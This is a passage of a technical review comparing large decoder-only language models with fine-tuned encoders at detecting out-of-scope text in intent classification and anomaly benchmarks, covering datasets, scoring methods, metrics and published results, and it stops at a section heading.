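# Large generative language models versus fine-tuned encoders at detecting out-of-scope text

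## Near and far shifts, the two kinds of model, and how detection is scored

Out-of-scope detection is the task of recognising that a text belongs to none of the classes a classifier covers. It arises mostly in dialogue systems, where the classifier assigns each request to an *intent* (the action the user wants) from a fixed list, and users often ask for things that aren't on it. Developers have usually fine-tuned an encoder such as BERT or RoBERTa, a language model with at most a few hundred million parameters, on examples of the known classes. Generative models with billions of parameters, such as Meta's LLaMA family, are a newer option. A comparison of the two needs to establish whether the larger size helps with requests that closely resemble the known classes, or mainly with requests so different that a small model would reject them anyway.

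A banking assistant might support three intents: reading out an account balance, transferring money and changing a PIN. The request "what's my account balance" is in scope. "What is the balance on my bills" is out of scope because the assistant has no intent for bills, even though almost every word in it could appear in an in-scope balance request. "Who was the first American in space?" is also out of scope, and it has nothing to do with banking.

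In a *near shift*, texts such as the bill query come from the same domain as the known classes but belong to classes the system lacks. In a *far shift*, texts such as the space query come from another domain, which in practice usually means another dataset. Liu, Zhan and colleagues (2023) define the terms this way in *How Good Are LLMs at Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, which is also the source of the three queries above. Uppaal, Hu and Li (2023), in *Is Fine-tuning Needed?*, call the same settings same-domain and out-of-domain shift.

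### The datasets

*An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction* (Larson, Mahendran and colleagues, 2019) introduced CLINC150, a dataset built for this problem. Crowd workers wrote 22,500 in-scope queries for 150 intents, fifteen in each of ten domains such as banking, travel, and kitchen and dining. Each intent has 100 training, 20 validation and 30 test queries. Another 1,200 queries, such as "how are my sports teams doing", fit none of the intents, and 1,000 of these are test data. Some were failed attempts to write a query for a known intent. Workers wrote others in response to prompts on topics the researchers found on Quora, Wikipedia and elsewhere.

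Banking77 has 13,083 customer-service queries and 77 intents, all from banking, and some intents are as similar as a compromised card and a lost or stolen card. It contains no out-of-scope queries, so using it for detection requires holding out some intents or adding queries from another source.

20 Newsgroups is a topic-classification dataset with twenty classes and roughly 19,000 texts. SST-2 contains short movie reviews labeled positive or negative, with more than 67,000 for training. Neither includes out-of-scope texts, so researchers mostly pair them with unrelated datasets, such as sentences from translation corpora or sentence pairs from natural language inference, where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another.

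SNIPS contains 14,484 requests to a voice assistant and has only seven intents. Unlike the datasets without out-of-scope texts, ROSTD has out-of-scope sentences, which annotators wrote to add to an existing dialogue dataset about alarms, reminders and weather.

### Competing lines between near and far

Papers turn the definitions of near and far into tests that differ a good deal in difficulty. Liu and colleagues take a single CLINC150 domain, banking or travel, and treat half of its intents as known and the other half as out-of-scope, so every test query comes from that domain. Zhang, Hashimoto and colleagues (2021), in *Are Pre-trained Transformers Robust in Intent Classification?*, also stay within one domain, but they pick the hidden intents by hand for their similarity to the remaining ones. From CLINC150's fifteen banking intents they hide five, including "balance" and "transfer", and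 keep "bill balance" and "transactions" as known. Liu and colleagues' hidden half may include intents that are easy to tell apart from the known ones, whereas the five hand-picked intents are meant to include none, so the same model can score differently on the same domain under the two designs.

A second tradition hides a share of a dataset's intents. *Deep Open Intent Classification with Adaptive Decision Boundary* (Zhang, Xu and Lin, 2020) keeps 25, 50 or 75% of the classes as known and merges the rest into one "open" class. *Beyond the Known* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2024) uses the same three settings. On Banking77 this leaves about 19, 38 or 58 known intents, and every hidden intent is near. CLINC150 has ten domains. If the known intents are chosen at random, a hidden intent has on average between three and four known intents from its own domain in the 25% setting and more than ten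 in the 75% setting. The percentage therefore changes both the number of classes the model must tell apart and the number of known classes close to each hidden one. Zhang, Xu and Lin also list 5,700 test queries for CLINC150, which equals its 4,500 in-scope test queries plus all 1,200 out-of-scope ones, so their open class appears to mix hidden intents with the benchmark's own out-of-scope queries.

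Papers disagree on whether the dataset's own out-of-scope queries are near or far. Larson and colleagues describe them as similar in style, and often in topic, to the in-scope queries. Zhang, Hashimoto and colleagues sampled 100 of them and found that four were about banking and none about credit cards. Both descriptions can be true because a query's distance depends on the classes a classifier supports, and the two descriptions refer to different classifiers. "Create a contact labeled mom" is close to the supported request "send a text to mom saying i'm on my way" for an assistant with all 150 intents, but far from everything that a banking assistant supports.

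Arora, Huang and He (2021), in *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, split the representation of a text into semantic features, whose distribution depends on the label, and background features, whose distribution does not. In a *semantic shift*, an unseen class appears, as when a flight-booking system receives a request for meal vouchers. In a *background shift*, the domain or style changes but the labels still apply, as when a sentiment classifier for film reviews receives book reviews. A text can therefore be far from the training data without being out of scope. Book reviews differ greatly from film reviews in vocabulary, but they can still be labelled "positive" or "negative", so a sentiment classifier has no obvious reason to reject them. Zhou, Liu and Chen (2021), in *Contrastive Out-of-Distribution Detection for Pretrained Transformers*, accordingly do not treat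 SST-2 and IMDB, a set of longer movie reviews, as out-of-scope to each other. Uppaal and colleagues do include that pair, as a background shift.

Arora, Huang and He also leave out inputs from an entirely different task, arguing that users normally know what a system is for. This is a fair criticism of much of the far-shift literature, since few people would submit translation sentences to a newsgroup classifier. It applies less to a chat window, where people type anything.

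Papers use some of these terms differently. Wang and colleagues call every unsupported intent "out-of-domain", including a hidden banking intent in Banking77, but Uppaal and colleagues exclude that case from the term. "ID" means "in-distribution" in most papers, but Zhang, Hashimoto and colleagues use it for "in-domain", so their "ID-OOS" queries are near and out of scope.

### Encoders and decoder-only models

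Language models process text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and compute a vector for each one. In an encoder, each token's vector depends on the tokens on both sides of it. BERT's pretraining consisted largely of filling in words removed from a text, and RoBERTa's follows the same idea. To build a classifier, developers add one layer that maps a vector representing the text to a score for each class, and then fine-tune on labelled examples. In a decoder-only model, such as GPT or LLaMA, each token's vector depends only on that token and the ones before it, and the model is trained to predict the next token. Yang, Han and colleagues (2026) write in *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* that encoder-only models are usually used for tasks like classification and decoder-only models for generating text.

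This difference determines how to compute a text's embedding, the single vector that stands for the whole text. Encoders put a special marker before the first word. Because the marker's vector draws on everything that follows, Uppaal and colleagues use it as the embedding, as do Zhou and colleagues. Zhang, Xu and Lin instead average the vectors of all tokens. In a decoder-only model, later words cannot influence the vector of a marker at the start, so Liu and colleagues use the last token's vector, the only one that can draw on the whole text.

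The two kinds of model also differ in size. RoBERTa has about 110 million parameters in its base version and 355 million in its large one, while the LLaMA models that Liu and colleagues tested have 7 to 65 billion, which makes them roughly 20 to 600 times as large, depending on the versions compared. To separate the effects of architecture and scale, Arora, Huang and He paired the RoBERTas with the two smallest versions of GPT-2, a decoder-only model, which are similar in size at 117 and 345 million parameters. Comparing RoBERTa with LLaMA does not control for size. If LLaMA does better, we cannot tell from that comparison alone whether the cause is its size, its training task or the text in its training data.

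### Four scores

Most detectors give each input a single score and compare it with a threshold. In the formulas below, a high score means the input is probably out of scope. Let $h$ be the embedding of the input, $K$ the number of known classes, $w_j$ the weight vector for class $j$ in the classification layer, and $z_j = w_j^\top h$ the raw output (the *logit*) for class $j$.

**Maximum softmax probability** starts from the probabilities that the classifier assigns to the known classes:

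$$s_{\text{MSP}} = 1 - \max_j p_j, \qquad p_j = \frac{e^{z_j}}{\sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{z_k}}$$

Using a classifier's confidence to detect out-of-scope text assumes that the classifier will be less confident about a text that fits none of its classes. But its probabilities are normalized to sum to one over the known classes, so an input that matches one class badly and the others even worse can still produce a confident answer.

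**Energy** keeps the information that this division throws away:

$$s_{\text{energy}} = -\log \sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}$$

Suppose there are two classes, and one input has logits 5 and 1 while another has 1 and −3. The gap between the logits is four in both cases, so both inputs get a top probability of 0.982 and a softmax score of 0.018. Their energy scores are −5.02 and −1.02. The second input has weaker evidence for both classes, and only its higher energy score suggests that it is more likely to be out of scope.

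**Mahalanobis distance** needs no classification layer. It uses the embeddings of a set of labelled in-scope texts, from which one computes the mean $\mu_j$ of each class and a single covariance matrix $\Sigma$ for all classes:

$$s_{\text{Maha}} = \min_j \, (h - \mu_j)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h - \mu_j)$$

The Mahalanobis score is the squared distance from a text's embedding to the nearest class mean, with each direction rescaled by how much in-scope texts normally vary along it. A small deviation in a direction where in-scope texts hardly vary therefore adds a lot to the score. The method assumes that each class forms a roughly Gaussian cloud with the same covariance, and it needs enough examples to estimate that covariance. With one example per class, each example is its own class mean, so the estimated covariance is zero and the score is uninformative.

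**Cosine distance** compares the input with individual in-scope examples $h_i$ and keeps the best match:

$$s_{\text{cos}} = 1 - \max_i \cos(h, h_i)$$

Cosine distance uses only the angle between vectors and needs neither class labels nor a covariance estimate. Uppaal and colleagues use a similar nearest-neighbour score, the Euclidean distance to the $k$-th nearest in-scope example after all embeddings are scaled to length one. For vectors of length one, the squared Euclidean distance equals $2 - 2\cos$, so with $k = 1$ the two scores rank inputs identically. Cosine distance works poorly where all of a model's embeddings point in nearly the same direction, a property known as anisotropy.

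Two papers print the Mahalanobis score with the wrong sign for their own rules. Zhou and colleagues state that a high score means out-of-scope, but their formula has a minus sign in front, which reverses it. Uppaal and colleagues accept inputs with high scores, but their formula lacks the minus sign that this rule requires.

Mahalanobis and cosine distance work unchanged on a decoder-only model because they need only an embedding. Softmax probability and energy need one logit per class, but a model that answers by writing out the class name has logits only for tokens. Liu and colleagues therefore use only the first token of each class name. If the model's vocabulary splits "positive" into "posi" and "tive", they use the probability of "posi" as the next token as the probability of the class, and the energy sum runs over the logits of these first tokens. Where two names begin with the same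 token, they rename one before training, for example from "position" to "location". This method takes little computation, but it makes the score depend on the wording of the labels, which makes no difference to an encoder's classification layer. Another family of scores ignores classes and uses the probability that a generative model assigns to the text, most often as a likelihood ratio between a general model and its fine-tuned version.

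### AUROC, FPR95 and out-of-scope recall on ten texts

Suppose we use one of these scores, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, to rate ten requests to the banking assistant. The numbers are invented.

| Request | Kind | Score |
|---|---|---|
| what's my account balance | in scope | 0.05 |
| send 50 dollars to my savings | in scope | 0.10 |
| change my PIN | in scope | 0.15 |
| how much is in checking | in scope | 0.20 |
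| what is the balance on my bills | near | 0.25 |
| pay my sister back for dinner | in scope | 0.30 |
| freeze my card | near | 0.45 |
| am I broke | in scope | 0.55 |
| who was the first American in space | far | 0.80 |
| play some jazz | far | 0.95 |

AUROC is the probability that a random out-of-scope text has a higher score than a random in-scope text. Six in-scope and four out-of-scope texts make 24 pairs. The two far texts score higher than all six in-scope texts, which gives 12 correct pairs. The card request scores higher than five in-scope texts and the bill request higher than four, so 21 pairs are correct and the AUROC is 21/24, or 0.875. Random guessing would give 0.5.

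That average combines an AUROC of 1.0 on the far texts with one of 0.75 (9/12) on the near texts. If the test set had nine far texts for every near one, the same detector would have an AUROC of 0.975, and a reader who saw only that figure could easily conclude that the problem was solved.

FPR95 is the share of out-of-scope texts wrongly accepted when the threshold accepts 95% of in-scope texts. Five out of six is only 83%, so here the threshold has to accept all six, up to "am I broke" at 0.55. That threshold also accepts both near out-of-scope texts but neither far one, so FPR95 is 50%. Without that oddly phrased balance request, the threshold would drop to 0.30, only the bill query would be wrongly accepted, and FPR95 would be 25%. AUROC would change less, from 0.875 to 0.95. A few hard in-scope texts can therefore change FPR95 a lot, which may be part of the reason when two papers report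 very different values for similar models.

The metric is also defined with the two classes swapped. Zhou and colleagues and Liu and colleagues (who call it FAR@95) use the definition just given. Arora, Huang and He set the threshold so that the detector catches 95% of the *out-of-scope* texts, then measure the share of in-scope texts it wrongly rejects. On the ten requests, the detector must then reject every text scoring 0.25 or higher, including two of the six in-scope texts (33%). The same scores give 50% under the first definition. AUROC does not depend on which class is treated as the target, because the same pairs are correctly ordered either way.

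Out-of-scope recall is the share of out-of-scope texts that the system rejects at the threshold it uses. With a threshold of 0.40, the assistant rejects three of the four, so recall is 75%, but it also rejects one good request ("am I broke"). Precision, the share of rejected texts that are out of scope, is therefore also 75%, and so is the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Wang and colleagues and Zhang, Xu and Lin report F1. With a threshold of 0.60, recall falls to 50% and the assistant rejects no good requests. A system that rejected everything would have 100% recall, so papers also report accuracy on the in-scope classes.

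Larson and colleagues nonetheless put recall first, because an assistant that misses an out-of-scope query gives a completely wrong answer, whereas one that rejects an in-scope query merely asks the user to try again or lists what it supports. But recall depends on the choice of threshold as well as the quality of the score. Zhang, Hashimoto and colleagues choose the threshold that maximises in-scope accuracy plus out-of-scope recall on a development set, which requires out-of-scope examples in advance. Uppaal and colleagues need only in-scope texts, since they set the threshold to accept a fixed share of them. For a model that receives the list of intents in its instructions and replies with an intent or the word "unknown", however, only recall and F1 can be reported, because AUROC and FPR95 require a score to rank and the replies don't contain one.

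## Frozen models: distances between pretrained embeddings

The simplest detector applies a distance score to the embeddings of a pretrained model, with no further training on the known classes. Any separation between in-scope and out-of-scope text therefore has to come from pretraining.

Uppaal, Hu and Li showed in *Is Fine-tuning Needed?* that frozen RoBERTa detects far-shift text almost perfectly. A larger model therefore has very little room to improve on far shift, but this result gives no reason to expect the same on near shift.

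### Far shift

Liu and colleagues tested frozen LLaMA models with 7, 13, 30 and 65 billion parameters. They also reran frozen RoBERTa-large because they calculate the scores differently from Uppaal and colleagues. The in-scope texts come from SST-2 in one test and 20 Newsgroups in the other, and the out-of-scope texts come from datasets for other tasks. They used embeddings of the in-scope validation set as reference points. Each cell gives AUROC and then FPR95.

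| Frozen model | SST-2, Mahalanobis | SST-2, cosine | 20 Newsgroups, Mahalanobis | 20 Newsgroups, cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large | 0.971 / 15.2% | 0.919 / 41.4% | 0.998 / 0.2% | 0.998 / 0.2% |
| LLaMA-7B | 0.991 / 0% | 0.990 / 0.6% | 0.997 / 0% | 0.998 / 0% |
| LLaMA-13B | 0.992 / 0% | 0.990 / 0.5% | 0.996 / 0.6% | 0.993 / 0.4% |
| LLaMA-30B | 0.994 / 0.3% | 0.991 / 0.9% | 0.995 / 0.5% | 0.995 / 0.2% |
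| LLaMA-65B | 0.991 / 0.7% | 0.990 / 0.7% | 1.000 / 0% | 0.999 / 0% |

On 20 Newsgroups, RoBERTa-large and LLaMA-7B tie. Newsgroup posts differ from single sentences in length and layout as well as topic, so even a weak embedding may be enough to separate the two.

On SST-2, by contrast, frozen RoBERTa-large accepts 41.4% of the out-of-scope texts with cosine distance, while LLaMA-7B accepts 0.6%. With Mahalanobis distance, RoBERTa accepts 15.2% and LLaMA none, which suggests that much of RoBERTa's error comes from using cosine distance on its embeddings. Liu and colleagues attribute the problem to the narrow cone in which those embeddings lie. So "near perfect" overstates RoBERTa's performance on this dataset, and a large model does help with some far shifts.

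It isn't clear that the larger size helps, though. On SST-2, LLaMA-7B already does as well as the 65B model, so all of the improvement comes between RoBERTa-large and LLaMA-7B, which differ in more than size. Other decoder-only models of about 7 billion parameters do nearly as well. With cosine distance on SST-2, Liu and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.983 for the older OPT-6.7B and 0.997 for LLaMA-2-7B.

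These results depend on using distances. Softmax and energy scores rely on the class names, which a frozen model has not been trained to answer with. With 20 Newsgroups as the in-scope data, the softmax score's AUROC is between 0.441 and 0.622 depending on model size, and the energy score's is at most 0.571. On SST-2, the energy score of LLaMA-7B has an AUROC of 0.368, which is worse than guessing. Using a larger model does not fix these scores, as the 65B model has a lower softmax AUROC on SST-2 than the 7B model (0.776 against 0.905).

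Memory is another limit. At 32 bits per weight, a model with 7 billion parameters takes up 28 GB, against about 1.4 GB for RoBERTa-large, so developers often store the weights of large models with fewer bits, which is called quantization. Liu and colleagues measured its effect on LLaMA-7B with SST-2 as the in-scope data:

| Bits per weight | Mahalanobis AUROC | Cosine AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.991 | 0.990 |
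| 16 | 0.990 | 0.987 |
| 8 | 0.955 | 0.960 |

Halving LLaMA-7B's precision barely lowers its Mahalanobis AUROC, but at 8 bits the AUROC falls below the 0.971 of frozen RoBERTa-large. The 8-bit model takes up about 7 GB, five times as much as RoBERTa-large at full precision. Liu and colleagues ran this test only on a far shift. In-scope and out-of-scope texts are closer together under near shift, so the loss in AUROC could well be larger.

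### Near shift

Liu and colleagues' near-shift tests are the banking and travel splits of CLINC150. The cells again give AUROC and FPR95.

| Frozen model | Banking, Mahalanobis | Banking, cosine | Travel, Mahalanobis | Travel, cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 0.896 / 56.8% | 0.891 / 58.7% | 0.895 / 68.0% | 0.887 / 73.8% |
| LLaMA-13B | 0.905 / 40.8% | 0.903 / 51.4% | 0.942 / 48.5% | 0.922 / 73.0% |
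| LLaMA-30B | 0.895 / 47.2% | 0.910 / 42.4% | 0.926 / 45.8% | 0.928 / 52.3% |
| LLaMA-65B | 0.951 / 25.5% | 0.956 / 20.0% | 0.959 / 18.2% | 0.976 / 7.6% |

With cosine distance, AUROC rises with each increase in model size in both domains, from 0.891 to 0.956 in banking and from 0.887 to 0.976 in travel. More than half of each gain comes in the last step, from 30B to 65B (0.046 of 0.065 in banking, 0.048 of 0.089 in travel).

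A detector with an AUROC of 0.89 can still be of little use to an assistant. If we set the threshold so that a frozen LLaMA-7B accepts 95% of valid banking requests, it also accepts 59% of the unsupported ones (its FPR95). The 65B model accepts 20%, but Liu and colleagues needed four 80 GB graphics processors to run it. They consider only the 65B model satisfactory on near shift without fine-tuning.

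Larger models do not always do better. With Mahalanobis distance, the 30B model has a lower AUROC than the 13B model in both domains. This may be partly chance. CLINC150 has 450 test queries per domain, and if Liu and colleagues used those, each AUROC rests on roughly 225 in-scope and 225 out-of-scope queries. At that size, the standard error of one AUROC near 0.9 is about 0.015. They averaged over five seeds, which would reduce the error somewhat, but they report no measure of spread. The banking results for 7B, 13B and 30B are therefore hard to tell apart, while the jump to 65B is too large to dismiss as chance. FPR95 is noisier still, because its threshold depends on about eleven in-scope queries.

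Mahalanobis distance also requires inverting a covariance matrix, which is impossible in these tests because there are fewer embeddings than dimensions. Seven or eight known intents with 20 validation queries each give at most 160 embeddings, while LLaMA-7B's embeddings have 4,096 dimensions. The calculation therefore needs a substitute for the inverse, such as a pseudo-inverse, which ignores every direction in which the examples do not vary. Cosine distance does not use a covariance matrix, which may be why its results rise more steadily with model size.

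Liu and colleagues tested frozen RoBERTa-large on the two far shifts but not on the banking and travel splits. Their only near-shift RoBERTa result comes from a model fine-tuned on the known banking intents, which reached a cosine AUROC of 0.793, well below frozen LLaMA-7B. This makes it plausible that frozen RoBERTa would also score below LLaMA-7B, but fine-tuning can damage distance-based detection, so we can't infer the frozen score from the fine-tuned one.

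### Anomaly detection as a wider test

Text anomaly detection, a neighbouring field, offers more comparisons with frozen encoders. A detector gets mostly or entirely normal texts, without class labels, and has to find texts that do not fit. Researchers usually build the tests from classification datasets by treating some classes as normal and others as anomalous. Normal and anomalous texts then come from the same source, so many of these tests resemble near shift, although some anomalies are much easier to recognise than others.

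Xiao and Fan (2026), in *TEXT-ADBENCH*, built twelve such tests from eight datasets. In 20 Newsgroups, the for-sale group is anomalous and the other nineteen are normal. In a set of Reuters news stories, those about company earnings and acquisitions are normal and the rest are anomalous. In a set of paper abstracts, psychology is the normal field. In SST-2 and IMDB, positive reviews are normal and negative ones are anomalous. In the Enron test, emails from two heavily used accounts are normal and emails from accounts with a single message are anomalous. In a collection of text messages, spam is the anomaly. In the other five tests, one class of Wikipedia entries from DBpedia is normal and four others are anomalous.

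For the anomalies in *TAD-Bench*, Cao, Yang and colleagues (2025) chose texts that a platform might want to remove: spam emails and text messages, false claims about COVID-19, statements that fact-checkers rated as badly false (from the LIAR2 dataset), hate speech and offensive tweets. They reduced the anomalies to between 3% and 5% of each dataset and left them in the data used to fit the detectors, reasoning that real collections also contain unlabelled anomalies.

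In *AD-LLM*, Yang, Nian and colleagues (2024) held out one class per dataset and trained their detectors only on normal texts. The anomalies are world news in AG News, entertainment in BBC News, food in a set of New York Times articles, negative reviews in IMDB, and spam in text messages. Their scores for embedding-based detectors come from an earlier benchmark, NLP-ADBench.

All of these studies compare BERT's embeddings with newer ones, which come from different kinds of models. LLaMA, Mistral and Qwen are decoder-only models, while MiniLM is a small encoder. OpenAI has not published the size or architecture of its embedding models ada-002, 3-small and 3-large, and Cao and colleagues leave their parameter counts blank. Yang and colleagues compare BERT only with 3-large, so if 3-large does better, we can't draw firm conclusions about decoder-only models or scale.

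Xiao and Fan's LLaMA and Mistral models are versions of the released models modified with LLM2Vec, a method for turning decoder-only models into embedding models. LLM2Vec lets each token draw on the words to its right as well as to its left, and trains the model to predict masked tokens. It can then add *contrastive learning*, which pulls the embeddings of related texts together and pushes those of unrelated texts apart. The models are frozen in that they are not trained on the normal texts of each test, but they are no longer plain next-token predictors.

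### Which texts the newer embeddings help with

Xiao and Fan tested each embedding with ten detectors. The table gives the average AUROC over all ten for BERT-large (340 million parameters), for LLaMA-2-7B at three stages of LLM2Vec training, and for OpenAI's 3-large. The BERT column uses the mean of the token vectors, and the LLaMA columns use the vector of the end-of-sequence token. The last row averages the five DBpedia tests.

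| Test | BERT-large | LLaMA-2, masked prediction only | LLaMA-2, plus unsupervised contrastive | LLaMA-2, plus supervised contrastive | OpenAI 3-large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.55 | 0.47 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.52 |
| Reuters | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| IMDB | 0.45 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| SST-2 | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| Text-message spam | 0.52 | 0.62 | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.65 |
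| Enron | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.78 |
| Paper abstracts | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.59 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| DBpedia | 0.83 | 0.69 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.92 |

The contrastively trained LLaMA-2 models beat BERT on every test, most clearly on spam and the Enron emails. The margin is around 0.1 on Reuters and DBpedia, where BERT does fairly well.

Frozen embeddings do poorly on 20 Newsgroups when the out-of-scope texts come from another newsgroup. With advertisements as the out-of-scope texts, BERT-large has an AUROC of 0.55 and OpenAI's 3-large 0.52. The best average for any embedding is 0.72, from a Mistral model without contrastive training. When the out-of-scope texts came from other datasets, frozen RoBERTa-large and LLaMA-7B reached 0.998 on the same posts. The two experiments used different detectors and models, but the gap is so large that a far-shift score is hard to treat as evidence about near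 shift.

Sentiment is hard for a different reason. A good and a bad review of the same film use much the same words, and their embeddings lie close together because embeddings mostly reflect what a text is about. The large models do contain information about sentiment. In a smaller experiment, Xiao and Fan gave Mistral-7B a hundred positive SST-2 sentences and asked it to rate others for abnormality. This gave an AUROC of 0.82, compared with 0.54 for nearest-neighbour distances between embeddings from an LLM2Vec version of Mistral. A distance treats all directions of the embedding space alike, or weights them by how much normal texts vary along them, and neither method takes into account that this test is about sentiment.

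Averaging over ten detectors also understates how well BERT can do. Across all twelve tests, a nearest-neighbour detector reaches an AUROC of 0.698 with BERT and 0.777 on average over all embeddings. The local outlier factor, which compares how crowded a text's surroundings are with how crowded its neighbours' surroundings are, reaches 0.763 with BERT and 0.783 on average. Choosing a better detector for BERT therefore achieves a good part of the gain from a typical newer embedding, without extra computation. Xiao and Fan also list a best score per detector, but they pick the best embedding separately for each test, which requires labelled anomalies and overstates what a user would get.

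Cao and colleagues' results differ more sharply between kinds of text. The table below gives AUROC for INNE, one of their more reliable detectors, after they tuned its settings. INNE covers the embedding space with spheres, small where texts are dense and large where they are sparse, and scores a text by the sphere it falls into.

| Embedding | Parameters | Spam emails | Spam text messages | COVID-19 claims | LIAR2 | Hate speech | Offensive tweets | Average |
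|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 110 million | 0.77 | 0.66 | 0.84 | 0.66 | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.65 |
| MiniLM | 23 million | 0.96 | 0.65 | 0.82 | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.69 |
| stella | 435 million | 0.93 | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.41 | 0.52 | 0.69 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1.24 billion | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.71 |
| OpenAI ada-002 | unpublished | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.75 |
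| OpenAI 3-small | unpublished | 0.96 | 0.65 | 0.93 | 0.74 | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.73 |

Llama-3.2-1B beats BERT by 0.06 AUROC on average, and most of that comes from the two spam datasets. Spam is recognizable by its links, garbled spelling and stock phrases. On hate speech and offensive tweets, where the same words can be hostile or harmless depending on context, no model in the table scores above 0.59, and the Llama model does slightly worse than BERT. Even the 0.59 is weak evidence of better-than-chance detection, because the offensive-tweet dataset contains only 21 anomalies, which makes the standard error of an AUROC near 0.5 about 0.06.

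Spam text messages also show how a benchmark's design can penalise a good embedding. With a plain nearest-neighbour detector, BERT has an AUROC of 0.57 on them after tuning, and OpenAI's 3-large has 0.17. A score that far below 0.5 means the detector usually rates spam as more normal than ordinary messages. Cao and colleagues observe that spam embeddings form compact clusters, and their design leaves the spam in the reference data. Spam probably looks normal to the detector because each message's nearest neighbours are other spam messages a short distance away, and an embedding that groups similar messages more tightly would make this worse. An out-of-scope detector whose reference set contains only in-scope examples would not have this problem.

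In Yang and colleagues' results, OpenAI's 3-large beats BERT in 30 of 40 combinations of dataset and detector. With the best detector for each embedding, switching from BERT to 3-large raises AUROC from 0.77 to 0.92 on AG News, from 0.67 to 0.83 on the New York Times articles and from 0.50 to 0.74 on IMDB, but only from 0.93 to 0.97 on BBC News. These tests mostly hold out topics within one news source, which is close to near shift, so better embeddings do seem to help there. Text-message spam is again the exception, because although the best score rises from 0.72 to 0.79, BERT scores higher with five of the eight detectors.

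### Size, training and model family

Only Liu and colleagues vary model size within one family. Their four LLaMA models share an architecture and a training task, so the near-shift gain from 7B to 65B is the best evidence in these experiments that scale itself improves frozen embeddings. That evidence covers one family and two small domains, and most of the gain comes from a single model. All four models are also far larger than any encoder in the comparison, so the gain doesn't show whether going from 355 million parameters to 7 billion helps.

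Comparisons between BERT and newer models vary several things at once, but where the effects of size and training can be separated, training matters more. The clearest case is LLaMA-2 in Xiao and Fan's table. With masked prediction only, the 7-billion-parameter model does worse than BERT-large on Reuters (0.65 against 0.80) and DBpedia (0.69 against 0.83), although it is about twenty times as large. Contrastive training raises its scores to 0.92 and 0.94. The 8-billion-parameter LLaMA-3 scores 0.82 on Reuters with masked prediction only, so it differs more from LLaMA-2, its predecessor of nearly the same size, than from BERT-large.

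MiniLM has a fifth of BERT-base's parameters, and its developers trained it to place similar sentences close together. In Cao and colleagues' table, it matches BERT to within 0.02 or beats it on every dataset, and it also beats the Llama model on spam emails. Embedding the 3,578 emails on one consumer graphics card took 3.6 seconds with MiniLM, 65 seconds with BERT and 546 seconds with Llama-3.2-1B.

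These numbers make it hard to compare model families, partly because they depend on how a decoder-only model's token vectors are combined into one embedding. For the LLaMA-2 model with unsupervised contrastive training, Xiao and Fan measured 0.93 on one DBpedia test with the end-of-sequence vector and 0.78 with the mean of all token vectors. BERT scores 0.83 on that test, so the LLaMA-2 model beats BERT with the first method but not the second. Liu and colleagues used the last token, but Cao and colleagues averaged the token vectors for Llama and Qwen, so the Llama results in *TAD-Bench* may understate what the model can do.

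The newest embedding models in any of these comparisons are from 2024, even though Xiao and Fan's benchmark is dated August 2026. Later models may well be better, and the sensitivity to contrastive training suggests that they need not be larger to improve.

A fairer test of scale would compare the four frozen LLaMA models with a contrastively trained encoder, such as MiniLM or a larger relative, on the banking and travel splits. If the small encoder came close to LLaMA-7B's 0.89, only the 65B model would support the claim that size helps. If it fell well short, even the smallest LLaMA would have an advantage on near shift that an encoder does not gain from contrastive training.

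## Fine-tuning both kinds of model on the in-scope classes

Frozen models use information about the classes an assistant supports only through the reference examples used to compute the distance. Fine-tuning trains the model directly on labelled examples of those classes, and a fine-tuned LLaMA with 7 billion parameters matches a frozen one with 65 billion on near shift. It is harder to tell whether a fine-tuned encoder can do equally well, because the encoder's score in the most direct comparison is so low that it may have been poorly trained.

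### Training LLaMA to write the class name

Liu and colleagues turn classification into text generation. The model reads the input text and has to continue with the name of its class. If $x$ is the input and $a_1, \dots, a_L$ are the tokens of the class name, training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{i=1}^{L} \log p_\theta(a_i \mid x, a_1, \dots, a_{i-1})$$

For the request "what are my bills this month", whose class is "bill balance", the generative model's loss has one term for each token of "bill balance" and none for the tokens of the request. The model therefore learns to predict the class name from the request but is not trained to generate requests. At test time it generates a class name, which counts as correct only if it exactly matches the true one.

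LLaMA's own weights stay fixed during this training. LoRA adds the product of two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, to a weight matrix $W$, giving $W + BA$, and trains only $B$ and $A$. If $W$ is 4,096 by 4,096 and the thin matrices have an illustrative width of 8, $B$ and $A$ together contain 65,536 numbers, compared with 16.8 million in $W$. Liu and colleagues train for at most 50 epochs (passes through the training data) with a learning rate of $10^{-4}$ that declines linearly. After epoch 15, they stop if validation performance has dropped six times in a row. They report results from the epoch with the best in-scope performance on the validation set, so no out-of-scope text influences the choice.

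The alternative to generative training is to replace LLaMA's output layer with a classification layer, as in an encoder, and train the model on class numbers. Liu and colleagues trained LLaMA-7B both ways on all of SST-2. With the classification layer, the model overfitted more and all four scores detected out-of-scope text less well, especially the two distance scores. With generative training, detection stayed stable as in-scope accuracy rose. Uppaal and colleagues had earlier found that distance scores also worked less well in RoBERTa as fine-tuning continued.

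Liu and colleagues observe that under generative training the in-scope texts contract into one cluster per class, while the out-of-scope texts stay apart from all of them. A classification layer plausibly does worse because a layer with two sentiment classes rewards only one distinction between texts. Training can then remove all other information from the embedding, including whatever separates a film review from a translation sentence. A model that keeps its original output layer and has to pick the right token from the whole vocabulary is less able to discard that information.

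Such squeezing would do the most harm on SST-2, because it has only two classes and its out-of-scope texts come from other datasets. Liu and colleagues found that far-shift detection also declined with long generative training, mainly for the softmax and energy scores, both with the full training data and with a single example per class.

### Near shift with 1, 5, 10 and 100 examples per class

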